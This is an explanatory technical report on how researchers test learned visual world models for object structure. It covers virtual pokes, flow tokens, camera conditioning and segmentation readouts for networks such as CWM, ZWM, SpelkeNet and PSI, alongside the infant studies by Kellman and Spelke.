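# Testing learned visual world models for object structure by intervening on motion and camera

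## Visual world models, and what it means for one to have objects

A visual world model is a neural network that learns from video to predict how a scene will look, or how its parts will move, a moment later. Researchers have proposed such networks as accounts of how children come to understand the physical world and as components for robots, which must predict what a push or a grasp will do. The training videos generally have no labels that name objects or mark where one ends and the next begins.

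Given a photograph of a mug on a tray and a hint that the mug's body is moving left, a good network will predict that the handle moves left too. But the network may not represent the mug at all, and may only have learned to move neighbouring patches of similar glaze in the same direction. Researchers look for object structure by imposing hypothetical changes, such as moving one spot or shifting the camera, and grouping the image regions that the network predicts will move together.

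### Predicting one frame from another

These networks process images as small squares called patches. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026) divides each frame of 256 by 256 pixels into 1,024 patches of 8 by 8 pixels. The network trains on pairs of frames between 150 and 450 milliseconds apart. It receives the whole first frame and a random tenth of the second frame's patches, about 100, and predicts the rest. Training reduces the average squared difference between the predicted second frame and the real one. Learning to restore hidden parts of the data in this way is called masked prediction.

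*Unifying (Machine) Vision via Counterfactual World Modeling* (Bear, Feigelis and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier network of the same family that received even less of the second frame, with 99 percent hidden. Bear, Feigelis and colleagues reasoned that over about a quarter of a second one can predict most of a frame by copying large chunks of the previous frame to nearby places, and that those chunks correspond to independently moving objects. The first frame supplies the appearance of the scene, and the few visible patches of the second have to supply the motion. In one example, the camera follows a horse and rider. Revealing a single patch of background fixed the panning of the camera, the next patch set the position of horse and rider, and later patches filled in details such as the horse's legs. A patch of the second frame can therefore stand in for an action, so one can intervene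 on a scene given only a photograph of it.

Bear and colleagues use "token" for the patches themselves. *Discovering and using Spelke segments* (Venkatesh, Kotar and colleagues, 2025) uses it for a code from a finite vocabulary. An encoder turns each patch of 4 by 4 pixels into one of 65,536 codes, and a second encoder does the same for patches of motion. Further tokens, called pointers, give the codes' locations in the image, so the sequence can list locations in any order. The paper's network, SpelkeNet, has seven billion parameters and, like a language model, learns to predict the next token.

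The two designs differ when the future is uncertain. If a person's hand moves, the rest of the body may stay still or move with it. A network that minimises squared error predicts one future, which tends to be a blurred average when several are plausible. SpelkeNet assigns a probability to every code at a location and can sample different futures from those probabilities.

### Flow, segments and overlap

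Optical flow is the displacement of each image point between two frames. If the mug slides so that its image shifts 12 pixels to the left and nothing else moves, the flow is 12 pixels to the left at every point of the mug and zero elsewhere. If only the camera turns, the flow is nonzero nearly everywhere, even though no object has moved.

Segmentation means dividing an image into regions, each of them a set of pixels. A co-movement segment is the set of regions that a model predicts will move along with one location on which the experimenter has imposed a motion (a virtual poke). To score such a segment, researchers compare it with an outline that a human annotator drew. The usual measure is intersection over union, the number of pixels the two regions share divided by the number that lie in at least one of them:

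IoU(P, G) = |P ∩ G| / |P ∪ G|

where P is the predicted segment and G the annotated one. The mean over all annotated objects is the mIoU, which runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose the mug covers 1,000 pixels and the visible part of the tray covers 3,000, and poking either one returns both as a single segment of 4,000 pixels. The segment's IoU is 1,000/4,000 = 0.25 with the mug and 3,000/4,000 = 0.75 with the tray. The mIoU is therefore 0.50, even though the model has not separated the two objects.

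### Spelke objects and common fate

What the annotator should outline depends on what counts as an object. Work on poking world models takes its answer from developmental psychology. A Spelke object, after the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, is a bounded physical thing whose parts move together when something acts on it. Chen, Venkatesh and colleagues (2022), in *Unsupervised Segmentation in Real-World Images via Spelke Object Inference*, give a formal version. Two pieces of stuff belong to the same Spelke object if and only if, under any sequence of actions that keeps one of them in motion, the motion of the other relative to it is close to zero compared with the overall motion. (For a mug that turns on the spot, one has to measure the relative motion from a frame that turns with the mug, since the handle and the opposite wall head in different directions.)

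The word "any" in the definition means that two things fail the test if even one action separates them. The handle and body of the mug pass, because ordinary handling doesn't separate them. The mug and the tray fail, because although pushing the tray moves the mug too, lifting the mug leaves the tray behind. The result also depends on who or what is acting, since Chen and colleagues tie the set of actions to a particular actuator, such as a pair of human hands or a robot's gripper. A mug stuck to its tray could therefore be part of the tray for a weak gripper and a separate object for a strong hand.

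The idea that shared movement binds things together is much older than the definition. Gestalt psychologists in the early twentieth century called it common fate. They listed it with similarity, good continuation of edges and good form, and held that all of these reflect a single tendency to see the simplest arrangement.

Kellman and Spelke (1983), in *Perception of Partly Occluded Objects in Infancy*, tested whether four-month-old babies group surfaces in these ways. Each baby saw a black rod whose middle was hidden behind a tan block. The experimenters repeated the display until the baby's looking time had fallen by half. They then removed the block and alternated between showing a complete rod and showing two rod pieces with a gap between them. Babies tend to look longer at what is new to them, so a baby who had perceived a single rod behind the block should look longer at the two pieces,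 and a baby who had perceived two pieces should look longer at the complete rod.

Kellman and Spelke varied what moved. The figures below are the average increase in looking time, in seconds, from the last repetition of the original display to the first showing of each test display. Each row is based on 16 babies.

| What the babies saw first | Complete test object | Broken test object |
|---|---|---|
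| Rod moves behind a still block | 0.6 | 32.2 |
| Upper part of the rod moves, lower part stays still | 8.2 | 7.9 |
| Nothing moves | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| Block moves in front of a still rod | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Rod and block move together | 9.9 | 11.7 |
| Rod and an unlike red shape move together behind a still block | 5.4 | 19.6 |

When the rod moved as a unit, the babies then treated the complete rod as familiar and the broken one as new. When nothing moved, they showed no preference, although the visible ends matched in colour and lined up exactly. Babies who had first seen a complete or a broken rod in full view did tell the two apart, so poor eyesight does not explain the lack of preference. Babies also perceived a thin black rod and a speckled red polygon as connected when the two moved together, although they matched in neither colour nor alignment. Adults who saw the same displays judged even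 the motionless rod to be connected.

The fifth row is the closest to a mug riding on a tray. Kellman and Spelke suggest that the babies may have taken the rod and block for one object, since every visible surface was moving alike. The groups were small, and the main effect appears mostly in the first pair of test trials. The low figures for the moving block may only reflect the change from a moving display to a still one. Even so, the contrast between the first row and the third is large. Kellman and Spelke took the results as evidence against the Gestalt theory, which predicts that similarity and good form should also have led infants to group the visible parts. They proposed that infants start out with a notion of things that hold together and move as units.

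In a follow-up, Kellman, Gleitman and Spelke (1987) separated movement in the world from movement in the image by seating babies in a chair that swung back and forth. When the rod stood still, its image swept across the baby's field of view, and the babies responded as they had to a motionless rod. When the rod moved with the chair, so that its image hardly shifted, they perceived it as connected. This suggests that they relied on the rod's movement through the room rather than its movement in the image. The same ambiguity arises for world models, since movement in the image can come from the object or the camera, and experimenters deal with it by giving the network the camera's motion.

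Spelke's own account of objects involves more than co-movement. *Principles of Object Perception* (Spelke, 1990) sets out four principles. Cohesion requires an unbroken path of surface between any two points on an object, and boundedness requires that no such path join two distinct objects. Rigidity means that perceivers interpret objects as moving rigidly wherever they can, and no action at a distance means that they take separated objects to move independently. Spelke (1994) later listed cohesion, continuity and contact, where contact means that objects move together if and only if they touch.

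Spelke noted that the 1990 principles do not find the boundary between a horse and its rider, who touch and move together. The formal definition of Chen and colleagues separates them because it covers everything that could happen, including the rider dismounting. An infant, or a network trained on a single clip, has only the motion that occurred. With a predictive model, an experimenter can get around this limit by imposing one motion after another on the same still picture.

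Most segmentation in computer vision follows other conventions. For collections such as COCO and ADE20K, annotators outline the members of named categories in each image. Venkatesh and colleagues object that the resulting masks can merge things that move separately, split one thing into parts, or cover formless regions such as sky. The Segment Anything Model (SAM), which learned from human annotations, tends to segment whatever looks distinct, and in their examples it outlines logos on bottles, shadows and the lens of a camera. A logo printed on the mug is a valid segment by that standard, but it is not a Spelke object because it cannot move without the mug. Venkatesh and colleagues grant that category masks serve recognition well, but they argue that a robot about to grasp something needs to know what will move with it. In many pictures all the conventions pick out the same region, so a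 segment that fits the mug does not by itself show whether the network relied on the mug's appearance or on how it moves.

### Three claims about a model

Bear and colleagues write that their network learns the notion of a Spelke object "implicitly", by predicting which parts of a scene will move together. This claim could mean several things, each of which needs different evidence.

The weakest claim is that the model *predicts* as if objects existed, meaning that its outputs respect object boundaries. If the mug is pushed, the predicted motion covers its body and handle but not the tray. Evidence for this claim comes from input interventions, which are deliberate changes to what the network receives. The experimenter compares the predictions with and without the change and extracts a segment from the difference. This report calls that procedure a perturbation readout.

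A stronger claim is that the model *encodes* object membership. Its activations, the values its internal units take as it processes the picture, would then contain the information that the handle and body belong to the same object and the tray does not. A feature readout can provide evidence about this, for example by training a small classifier to tell from the activations at two patches whether both lie on the same object, then testing it on scenes it wasn't trained on.

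The strongest claim is that the model uses that encoding. To test this with an activation intervention, an experimenter could overwrite the activations at the handle so that they mark it as part of the tray. If the model relies on the encoding, it should now predict that the handle stays behind when the mug moves. Only this change in the prediction would support the claim, since almost any damage to a network will alter its output.

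USES presupposes ENCODES, but PREDICTS and ENCODES can each hold without the other. A network might predict the right motion from local cues such as continuous texture without encoding object membership anywhere. It may also hold good information about objects that never shows in its motion predictions. Aw and colleagues make this second point about DINOv3 and V-JEPA2, two networks in their comparisons that learn to produce internal features and do not output pictures. They write that low scores for these networks do not imply that useful representations are missing, only that they cannot be accessed without further training.

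### Models with slots and models without

Some models are designed to represent objects separately. A slot model has a fixed number of internal vectors, called slots, which compete to account for parts of the image. If the image shows a mug, a tray and a table, the designers hope each will get its own slot. MONet, Slot Attention, SAVi and C-SWM are slot models. An experimenter studying how such a model represents the mug knows to look in the slots, but needs a test to find out whether a given slot has captured the mug alone or the mug with its tray.

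Venkatesh and colleagues, who propose a rival approach, argue that slot models do not scale to complex real-world data. They say that with too many slots the solution degenerates and shows little structure, and with too few the model cannot reconstruct the scene. Chen and colleagues gave a somewhat more favorable assessment in 2022, writing that slot-based networks could segment realistic moving objects in video, but that none had used motion to learn to segment the many objects that are still at any given time.

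Chen and colleagues built grouping into their network, EISEN, in a different way. EISEN learns from optical flow how likely two image locations are to belong together. It then adjusts a map of vectors, one per location, until vectors from the same object point in nearly the same direction (cosine similarity near 1) and vectors from different objects are nearly perpendicular (cosine similarity near 0). The activations therefore encode object membership by design, but only as accurately as the network has learned it.

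The networks of Bear, Aw and Venkatesh and their colleagues have no such provision. They are standard transformers, which pass information between patches or tokens, and they are trained only to predict missing pixels or codes. If one of them groups handle and body together, it is because doing so improved its predictions. The architecture does not specify what form that grouping would take or which layers it would be in.

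## Moving one patch and seeing what follows

A transformer without slots has no obvious component that represents the mug, so experimenters alter the network's input as if one part of the scene had moved and record what else moves in the prediction. Bear and colleagues call their version Counterfactual World Modeling (CWM). They use "counterfactual" for any input deliberately changed from what the camera recorded.

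### Copying a patch to a new place

CWM needs one photograph and a trained predictor. To segment the mug, the experimenter takes these steps:

1. Choose a patch on the mug.
2. Make a second frame that is blank except for a copy of that patch, pasted a short distance from its original position.
3. Give the network the whole photograph as the first frame and the nearly blank image as the second, and have it predict the missing patches.
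4. Compute the optical flow from the photograph to the predicted frame.
5. Put every pixel with nonzero flow into the segment.

Write x for the photograph, x′_δ for the nearly blank frame with the patch shifted by δ, and Ψ for the network. The segment S is then:

x̂_δ = Ψ(x, x′_δ)

f_δ = Flow(x, x̂_δ)

S = { j : |f_δ[j]| > 0 }

One pasted patch can move a whole object in the prediction because the lopsided training made the network infer large movements from very few patches. Masked autoencoders, trained to complete single images with about 75 percent of the patches missing, are harder to steer. Bear and colleagues write that such networks need around a tenth of an image before their completions look plausible, which is a lot to compose by hand. Variants of Aw and colleagues' own network trained with equal shares of both frames hidden gave much poorer segments.

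The choice of patch matters too. If the experimenter copies a patch of plain glaze a few pixels to the left, onto more plain glaze, the result is equally consistent with a mug at rest. Bear and colleagues report that low-contrast patches and physically impossible shifts tend not to produce meaningful segments. The patches they call keypoints are better candidates. These are the patches of a real second frame that, when given to the network, most reduce its error on the rest of the frame. A photograph has no second frame, but a network can learn to predict from a still image where the keypoints would probably lie.

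### When one patch leaves the answer open

Even a well-chosen patch may not determine what else moves. If the body of the mug shifts to the right, someone may have pushed the mug across the tray or slid the tray with the mug on it. Bear and colleagues point out that a more accurate predictor makes this problem worse, since it has to allow for both events.

Bear and colleagues remedy this by adding a stop-motion patch, which they paste into the second frame exactly where it was in the first. A stop-motion patch on the tray indicates that the tray has stayed put, so the mug must have moved alone. To choose patches automatically, they sample a set of moving patches and a set of stopped ones. Two patches can share a set if shifting either of them alone produces motion over much the same region, and belong in different sets if the regions hardly overlap. They report that one or two extra moving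 patches and a similar number of stopped ones are usually enough to isolate an object.

A stop-motion patch supplies part of the answer. Once the input fixes the tray in place, the network no longer has to infer that the mug and tray can separate, only where the boundary between them is. However, the network's own predictions determine which patches are used, rather than a person who already knows where the objects are.

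Bear and colleagues also average over many pokes, varying the patch, the direction and the distance. Each location i then has a list v_i of the flow magnitudes it showed under the different pokes, and the affinity between two locations is the correlation between their lists:

affinity(i, j) = corr(v_i, v_j)

Suppose two pokes land on the mug and a third lands on a spoon beside it. The mug's body moves by 9, 9 and 0 pixels, its handle by 8, 8 and 0, and the spoon by 0, 0 and 7. The body and handle have a correlation of 1, even though the handle moves slightly less when the mug is poked. The body and spoon have a correlation of −1. A single failed poke now affects the result less, because it contributes only one entry to each list.

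Another remedy is to use a first, tentative segment to get a better one. Venkatesh, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Physical Dynamics with Counterfactual World Modeling*, start with a few shifted patches and threshold the flow to get the tentative segment. They then reveal more patches from that segment, all shifted in the same direction, and predict again, for three rounds in total. If only the left half of the mug moved at first, the extra patches make the motion clearer and the rest of the mug may follow. But the procedure can reinforce a mistake. If the tentative segment includes a strip of tray, the next round may paste in shifted pieces of tray, so that the network's input directly shows the tray moving.

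### Perturb, compare, aggregate

Aw and colleagues reduce all of this to a general recipe for their Zero-shot World Model (ZWM):

x_δ := perturb(x)

δΨ := compare(Ψ(x), Ψ(x_δ))

output := aggregate(δΨ)

Here x is the original input, x_δ the altered one, and δΨ the difference between the resulting predictions. Different choices of the three functions give different quantities from the same network without further training.

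The simplest case is optical flow between two real frames. Aw and colleagues find where a point on the mug's handle has moved by painting a small white dot, called a tracer, on that point in the first frame. The dot is a Gaussian blob with a standard deviation of 3 pixels and a peak of 255, the full range of each colour channel. They run the network once with the clean first frame and once with the marked one, revealing the same random patches of the second frame each time. The two predictions should differ mainly where the network has moved the dot. If the dot was at (100, 120) and the largest difference is at (88, 120), the flow at that point is (−12, 0), or 12 pixels to the left.

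A tracer can disappear when one of the revealed patches covers the place where it should land, because the predicted frame then shows the real, unmarked surface there. Bear and colleagues, who introduced the tracer, therefore repeat the measurement with different revealed patches and discard the runs with a weak response. If the response is weak every time, the point has probably gone behind something or left the picture.

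For segmentation, the perturbation is the shifted patch, the comparison is the flow between the photograph and the predicted frame, and the aggregation is a threshold. The photograph serves as the unperturbed prediction, since nothing moves in that case. ZWM uses the same network to generate a frame in which the mug has moved and then to track tracers from the photograph into that frame. The prompt also includes the corners of the image in their original places to indicate that the camera is still.

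Aw and colleagues repeat the poke in eight directions, with shifts of 25 to 35 pixels, and combine the eight masks. These shifts are large, between a tenth and a seventh of the width of a 256-pixel-wide image, or three to four times the width of a patch. Shifting several patches from the same object generally gives a more coherent prediction than shifting one, although one is often enough.

The network is a vision transformer. Each patch enters as 192 numbers, three colour values for each of its 64 pixels. A single learned placeholder vector replaces each hidden patch of the second frame, and a learned position code tells the patches apart. Aw and colleagues trained one version with 24 layers and 170 million parameters and another with 48 layers and a billion parameters. They trained both for 200,000 steps on batches of 512 frame pairs and computed the squared error only at the hidden patches.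 The training prompts always showed randomly scattered patches, whereas a segmentation prompt shows one displaced patch or cluster and four fixed corners, so the network has to generalise to that arrangement.

### Pokes of vanishing size

The network may treat a tracer that is too bright as a foreign object rather than part of the handle, and may fail to move one that is too faint along with the handle. Bear and colleagues avoid choosing a brightness by dividing the network's response by the size of the perturbation and letting that size shrink towards zero. This gives the derivative of the network's output with respect to its input.

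The full set of these derivatives is called the Jacobian. Its entry J(i, j, k, l) is the rate at which the prediction at position (k, l) in the second frame changes with the input at position (i, j) in the first. To find where the surface at (k, l) came from, one looks for the input position with the largest entry:

flow(k, l) = (k, l) − argmax over (i, j) of J(i, j, k, l)

If all the entries for (k, l) are close to zero, nothing in the first frame corresponds to that point, which suggests that a moving object has just uncovered it. For an image of 256 by 256 pixels, the Jacobian has about 4.3 billion entries, even with only one number per pair of positions. Standard software for training networks can compute products with it efficiently, so the experimenter doesn't need a separate run for each tracer.

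Segmentation can take the same form. Let y be the second frame, which for a still photograph is simply a copy of the first frame x. The affinity between locations i and j is then the change in flow at j per unit of imposed change at i:

affinity(i, j) = ∂ Flow(x, y)[j] / ∂y_i

Flow is a derivative of the predictor, so object segmentation is a second derivative. The resulting affinities are graded, which suits parts like a horse's leg that sometimes move with the trunk and sometimes move separately. Bear and colleagues propose turning these affinities into definite segments with the grouping step from Chen and colleagues' EISEN.

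The derivative form uses infinitesimal pokes, but larger ones can work better in practice. When Bear and colleagues used a separate flow network to estimate depth from an imagined camera movement, they got better flow if the imposed motion was larger than one pixel. ZWM uses shifts of 25 to 35 pixels.

### Why squared error blurs a moving hand

Because CWM and ZWM are trained with squared error, they predict a blurred average when a patch's motion fits more than one future, whichever patch is chosen. For example, if a patch on a person's hand is moved, the hand could be moving alone or the whole person could be stepping sideways, and the models predict a blend of the two.

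Take one pixel at the edge of the person's shoulder. If the body stays still, the pixel shows a dark shirt with a brightness of 40. If the body moves, it shows a pale wall with a brightness of 200. With both futures equally likely, the expected squared error of a prediction y is:

½(y − 40)² + ½(y − 200)²

The expected squared error is smallest at y = 120, where it equals 6,400. Predicting either of the two possible values would give 12,800. The best prediction is therefore a grey that occurs in neither future. The same happens all along the outline of the body, so the flow estimator has to match a sharp photograph against a blurred one. In the SpelkeNet paper, Venkatesh and colleagues show examples in which the resulting flow spreads over neighbouring objects and merges them into one segment.

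A stop-motion patch on the torso helps here because it rules out the step sideways. But the experimenter has then chosen which future to look at, so the prediction no longer shows how often the hand and the body move together.

### Pokes written as flow

SpelkeNet changes both how the experimenter specifies the motion and what the network returns. The poke is a flow token, which encodes a motion, and the experimenter uses a pointer token to attach it to a location. Pasting pixels was also inaccurate because a piece of the mug would look slightly different in its new position, where light and shadow would fall on it differently or something might cover it. A flow token for 10 pixels to the right avoids this problem, and it works on plain glaze as well as on a printed logo.

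The input for a poke is a sequence:

z = x ⊕ [c = 0] ⊕ (i, f)

Here x is the photograph's tokens, c = 0 is a token marking the camera as still, i is the location, f is the imposed motion, and ⊕ concatenates them. The network returns a probability for every possible motion at every other location.

SpelkeNet is a Local Random Access Sequence Modeling (LRAS) model with 32 layers and the same basic architecture as the language model LLaMA. Its vocabulary consists of codes for appearance, codes for motion, and a set of pointers for each. When a sequence ends with a motion pointer, the network predicts the motion at that location. Training reduces the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the code that came next. The loss excludes pointers because their order is random. The random order also means that in every training sequence with flow, the network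 at some point has the image and a single motion token. A virtual poke has the same form, so it is closer to SpelkeNet's training inputs than a single pasted patch is to ZWM's. A separate flow network produced the flow tokens for training.

Venkatesh, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Object Understanding with a Physically Controllable World Model*, extend the design to a network they call the Probabilistic Structure Integrator (PSI). It also has seven billion parameters, and it learned from three million video clips, or about 1.4 trillion tokens. Its training sequences contain the first frame, a camera token, the flow and then the second frame:

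X = r⁰ ∘ [c] ∘ f ∘ r¹

Here r⁰ and r¹ are the tokens of the two frames, f now stands for all the flow tokens between them, and ∘ has the same meaning as ⊕. During training, a random share of the flow tokens is missing, from none to all. PSI can therefore predict motion from a photograph and a poke, and then use that motion to generate the next frame. Given any partial description X of the scene and a location p that X does not cover, the network returns Pr[v | X, p], the probability of each possible content v at p.

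In both networks the encoder processes each patch alone, so changing one patch doesn't change the codes of the others, and the poke stays local. Most other image encoders mix information from the whole picture, so changing one of their codes can alter the far side of the image.

The decoder that turns codes back into flow combines neighbouring patches, so a motion code has no fixed meaning when decoded alone. To give each code j a fixed meaning, Venkatesh and colleagues pass many real flow fields through the encoder and average the motions that received that code. This average is a vector v_j, the typical motion for the code.

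With these vectors, the network's probabilities yield two maps. Let D_i(j) be the probability of code j at location i. The motion-probability map adds up the probabilities of all codes whose typical motion is longer than a threshold τ:

p_motion[i] = Σ D_i(j), over all j with |v_j| > τ

The expected displacement map is the probability-weighted average of the motions:

E_disp[i] = Σ D_i(j) · v_j, over all j

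A small example shows why both are useful. Suppose that before any poke, the network gives a point on the mug a 60 percent chance of staying still, a 25 percent chance of moving 8 pixels to the left and a 15 percent chance of moving 8 pixels to the right. The motion probability is 0.4, but the expected displacement is only 0.8 pixels to the left because the two directions nearly cancel. The motion-probability map is therefore the one that shows where a poke is worth trying, and its values should be low on walls and sky. After a poke, the expected displacement map shows how the network predicts the rest of the scene will move. If pushing one spot on the mug 10 pixels to the right gives another spot a 90 percent chance of moving the same distance and direction and a 10 percent chance of staying still, the expected displacement at that second spot is (9, 0).

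### Segmenting the mug

To get a segment, Venkatesh and colleagues poke the same spot in R different directions. For each poke f⁽ʳ⁾ they compute an expected displacement map E⁽ʳ⁾. At each location u they take the dot product of the poke and the expected displacement, then average over the pokes:

dot[u] = (1/R) Σ ⟨f⁽ʳ⁾, E⁽ʳ⁾[u]⟩, over r = 1, …, R

The dot product of two vectors (a, b) and (c, d) is ac + bd. It is large when both are long and point the same way, zero when they are perpendicular, and negative when they point in opposite directions.

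Suppose an experimenter pokes the body of the mug twice, first 10 pixels to the right and then 10 pixels upwards, and obtains these expected displacements:

| Region | Poke (10, 0) | Poke (0, 10) | Dot products | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body of the mug | (9, 0) | (0, 9) | 90 and 90 | 90 |
| Handle | (8, 0) | (0, 8) | 80 and 80 | 80 |
| Tray | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | 10 and 0 | 5 |
| Wall | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 and 0 | 0 |

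A threshold of 40 keeps the body and the handle and drops the tray and the wall. The sideways push drags the tray along slightly, but the lift leaves it behind. The CWM rule is to keep every pixel with nonzero flow. Taken literally, it would have included the tray in the segment if only the sideways push had been used.

Otsu's method, a standard procedure for dividing an image into light and dark, can choose the threshold automatically, so nobody has to pick 40 by hand. It selects the threshold that makes the two groups as distinct as possible, scoring each split by the between-group variance w₀w₁(μ₀ − μ₁)², where w₀ and w₁ are the shares of pixels in the two groups and μ₀ and μ₁ are their average values. Suppose the body covers 900 pixels, the handle 100, the tray 3,000 and the wall 6,000. Separating the body and handle from the tray and wall scores about 686, while keeping only the body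 scores 627 and keeping everything except the wall scores 162. Otsu's method therefore selects the whole mug, and any threshold between 5 and 80 gives the same result. The margin over the body alone is narrow because the handle's hundred pixels have little effect on the averages.

Otsu's method always divides the image in two, even when the values have no natural gap. If the tray's average were 45, the method would still produce a threshold and a segment with a crisp outline, and a reader could not tell from the outline alone how uncertain the prediction was.

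Comparing each displacement with the direction of the poke also filters out unrelated motion. SpelkeNet often predicts some movement on objects that were not poked. Suppose it predicts that a curtain behind the mug will sway by (6, 0) however the mug is poked. A poke to the right gives the curtain a product of 60, and a poke to the left gives −60, so the average is zero. The two pokes in the table would leave the curtain with an average of 30, so they are not enough. Venkatesh and colleagues use eight directions and sample three complete flow fields for each. PSI follows the same procedure with eight pokes and takes the dot product with sampled flow fields directly.

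### Sampling all at once or one location at a time

The program can turn the probabilities into a flow field in two ways. In parallel sampling, the network computes the probabilities at all locations from the photograph and the poke, and the program samples a motion for each location independently. In sequential sampling, the program picks a location at random, samples its motion, adds the result to the input and runs the network again for the next location, so each new motion depends on those already sampled. Different random orders also lead to different futures. For example, a horse may end up in one pose if the program starts with its torso and in another if it starts with a leg.

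In the example of the person with the moving hand, suppose ten patches on the torso move together in half of all futures and stay still together in the other half. Parallel sampling draws each patch separately, so the chance that all ten agree is 2 × (½)¹⁰, or about 0.2 percent. Nearly every sample would show a torso with some pieces moving and others still. With sequential sampling, the other nine patches match the first, provided the network has learned that they go together.

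Each draw from either method is a definite motion, so neither produces the grey smear that squared error does. The expected displacement map still averages over possible motions. If a poke moves the hand by 10 pixels and the torso follows half the time, the torso's expected displacement is 5 pixels, the same as for a torso that always moves exactly 5 pixels. Because this averaging happens after the network has assigned probabilities to the motions, the experimenter can tell the two cases apart by looking at individual samples, which CWM and ZWM don't provide.

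If the network's probabilities were perfectly consistent with one another, the average over many sequential samples would equal the map from a single parallel computation. But Venkatesh and colleagues find that sequential sampling works better, especially for people and deformable things, although parallel sampling gives reasonable results with much less computation. Sequential sampling probably works better because the network predicts a patch's motion more accurately when it also has the motion of several other patches as input.

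### Finding every object without a chosen point

So far, a person has had to point at the mug. A robot that clears a table has to find the movable objects itself, and the four methods differ most in how they find them.

In the later CWM paper, Venkatesh and colleagues segment the image one object at a time. After extracting a segment, they reveal patches from outside it, poke a location that no segment covers yet, and repeat.

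SpelkeNet instead relates every location to every other. The program samples N places to poke from the parts of the image with a high motion probability. At each place it applies R pokes, and for each poke it samples T flow fields. It then strings together all the motions that a location u showed, two numbers at a time, into a descriptor φ[u] of length 2NRT. With 100 places, eight directions and three samples, each location would have 4,800 numbers. The affinity of two locations is the dot product of their descriptors:

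A[u, v] = φ[u]ᵀ φ[v]

We can treat the displacements in the mug table as sampled motions from poking one place in two directions, with one sample per direction. The body then has the descriptor (9, 0, 0, 9), the handle (8, 0, 0, 8), the tray (1, 0, 0, 0) and the wall (0, 0, 0, 0). The affinity between two patches is the dot product of their descriptors, which is 72 + 72 = 144 for body and handle, 9 for body and tray, and zero for the wall with anything. The tray's affinity with itself is only 1, lower than its affinity with the mug, because a dot product grows with the distance moved and nobody has poked the tray yet. The program therefore needs pokes on every object it is meant to find.

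The affinity matrix can contain information that the expected displacement map lacks. Suppose that after a poke to the hand, the upper arm and the torso each move 10 pixels in half of the samples. If they always move in the same samples, their dot product averages 50. If they move independently, it averages 25, and if one moves only when the other stays still, it is zero. Each part's expected displacement is 5 pixels in all three cases. Only sequential sampling can reveal this difference, since parallel sampling draws the two motions independently.

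From the matrix, the program extracts segments in a loop:

1. Among the poked locations, take the one with the highest average affinity to the whole image.
2. Apply Otsu's method to its row of affinities to get a first mask.
3. Average the rows of all remaining poked locations inside that mask and apply Otsu's method again to get a refined mask.
4. Save the refined mask, drop the poked locations that lie inside it, and start over until none remain.

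Averaging the rows in the third step makes the result less dependent on any single poke. The procedure tends to find large, freely moving things first because they have high affinity with many pixels.

Venkatesh and colleagues drop the matrix in PSI. They sample locations that are likely to move, segment each one with the averaged dot product, and apply non-maximum suppression, which keeps one segment from each group that overlaps heavily. Pokes to the mug's body and handle should both return the mug, so only one copy is kept. A poke to the tray may return the tray with the mug on it. The mug covers only a quarter of that segment, so both segments would normally remain, and the mug's pixels would belong to both.

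## Holding the camera still, and imagining it moving

Along with the poke, SpelkeNet, PSI and ZWM all receive some sign that the camera is still. Without one, the poke is ambiguous. If the mug's image moves left, someone may have pushed the mug, or the camera may have turned right, which would also shift the tray, the table and the wall. If the network predicts a camera turn, the whole predicted image shifts and the co-movement segment covers everything.

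Experimenters also use camera conditioning to impose a camera motion on a motionless scene and have the network predict how each part will shift in the image. They can then group the parts that shift alike. Because of the geometry of image formation, these groups reflect distance from the camera.

### What a moving camera does to the image

In the pinhole model of a camera, a point at sideways position X and depth Z appears at horizontal image position x = fX/Z, where f is the focal length in pixels. Suppose the camera moves by a small amount (T_x, T_y, T_z) to the right, down and forward, and turns by small angles (ω_x, ω_y, ω_z) about the same three axes. A point that stays fixed in the world then has the horizontal flow:

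u = (−f·T_x + x·T_z)/Z + (xy/f)·ω_x − (f + x²/f)·ω_y + y·ω_z

The vertical flow has the same form. Depth divides only the translation terms, so turning the camera shifts points at the same image position equally, whether they are near or far. If the camera slides sideways by T without turning, only the first term remains, and the flow has size fT/Z.

Take a focal length of 500 pixels, two mugs 0.5 metres away and a wall at 2.5 metres. Three different events move the first mug's image 50 pixels to the left:

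| Event | First mug | Second mug | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone pushes the first mug 5 cm to the left | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| The camera slides 5 cm to the right | 50 | 50 | 10 |
| The camera turns 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) to the right | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The last row holds near the centre of the image. A poke on the first mug specifies only the first column, and the network has to fill in the other two. *4D Primitive-Mâché* (2025) reconstructs moving scenes from ordinary video and has the same ambiguity, because it is hard to tell from matched points in two images whether the camera or the scene moved.

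### Three ways to keep the camera still

Bear and colleagues train a version of their network with head-motion data as well as the visible patches. The data come from motion sensors in the camera, whose readings are included in some large video collections. Animals get similar information from the balance organs of the inner ear, the angle of the neck and their own motor commands. This information may have let the infants in the swinging chair tell the rod's movement from their own. To segment the mug, the experimenter supplies the shifted patch and a head motion of zero. Bear and colleagues write that the resulting flow is "nearly always restricted to objects rather than backgrounds", but they do not say how often it spreads to the background without the zero head-motion input.

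To hold the camera still in SpelkeNet and PSI, the experimenter uses the zero camera token. PSI makes its camera tokens by binning the six numbers that describe a change in the camera's position and orientation. Venkatesh and colleagues include these tokens in training only for clips where the camera's motion is available, so what the network learns about a still camera depends on those clips. They also use the zero token to compute SpelkeNet's motion-probability map, before any poke. Without it, the map would include the chance that the camera moves, and a wall could score as highly as a mug.

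ZWM has no camera input, so it has to infer from the unchanged corners of the image that the camera did not move. This needs no sensor data, so it suits a network trained on plain video. But the corners must have enough texture, since a corner of blank wall looks the same after a small turn. Distance also matters. By the flow equation, if the corners show buildings 50 metres away, a 5 cm slide of the camera moves them by half a pixel and the mug by 50 pixels. Unchanged corners therefore rule out a turn of the camera but not a slide, unless at least one of them shows something close.

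Aw and colleagues use a similar method to test physical prediction in scenes where a hand moves one or two objects. They show ZWM where the hand ends up and keep patches along the image border fixed. In nearly all cases, ZWM's prediction is closer to the real outcome than the starting frame is, which counts as correct. A network that mistook the hand's movement for a camera pan would have shifted the background and often failed. The result is therefore consistent with the fixed border preventing this mistake, though showing the hand's final position may account for much of the success.

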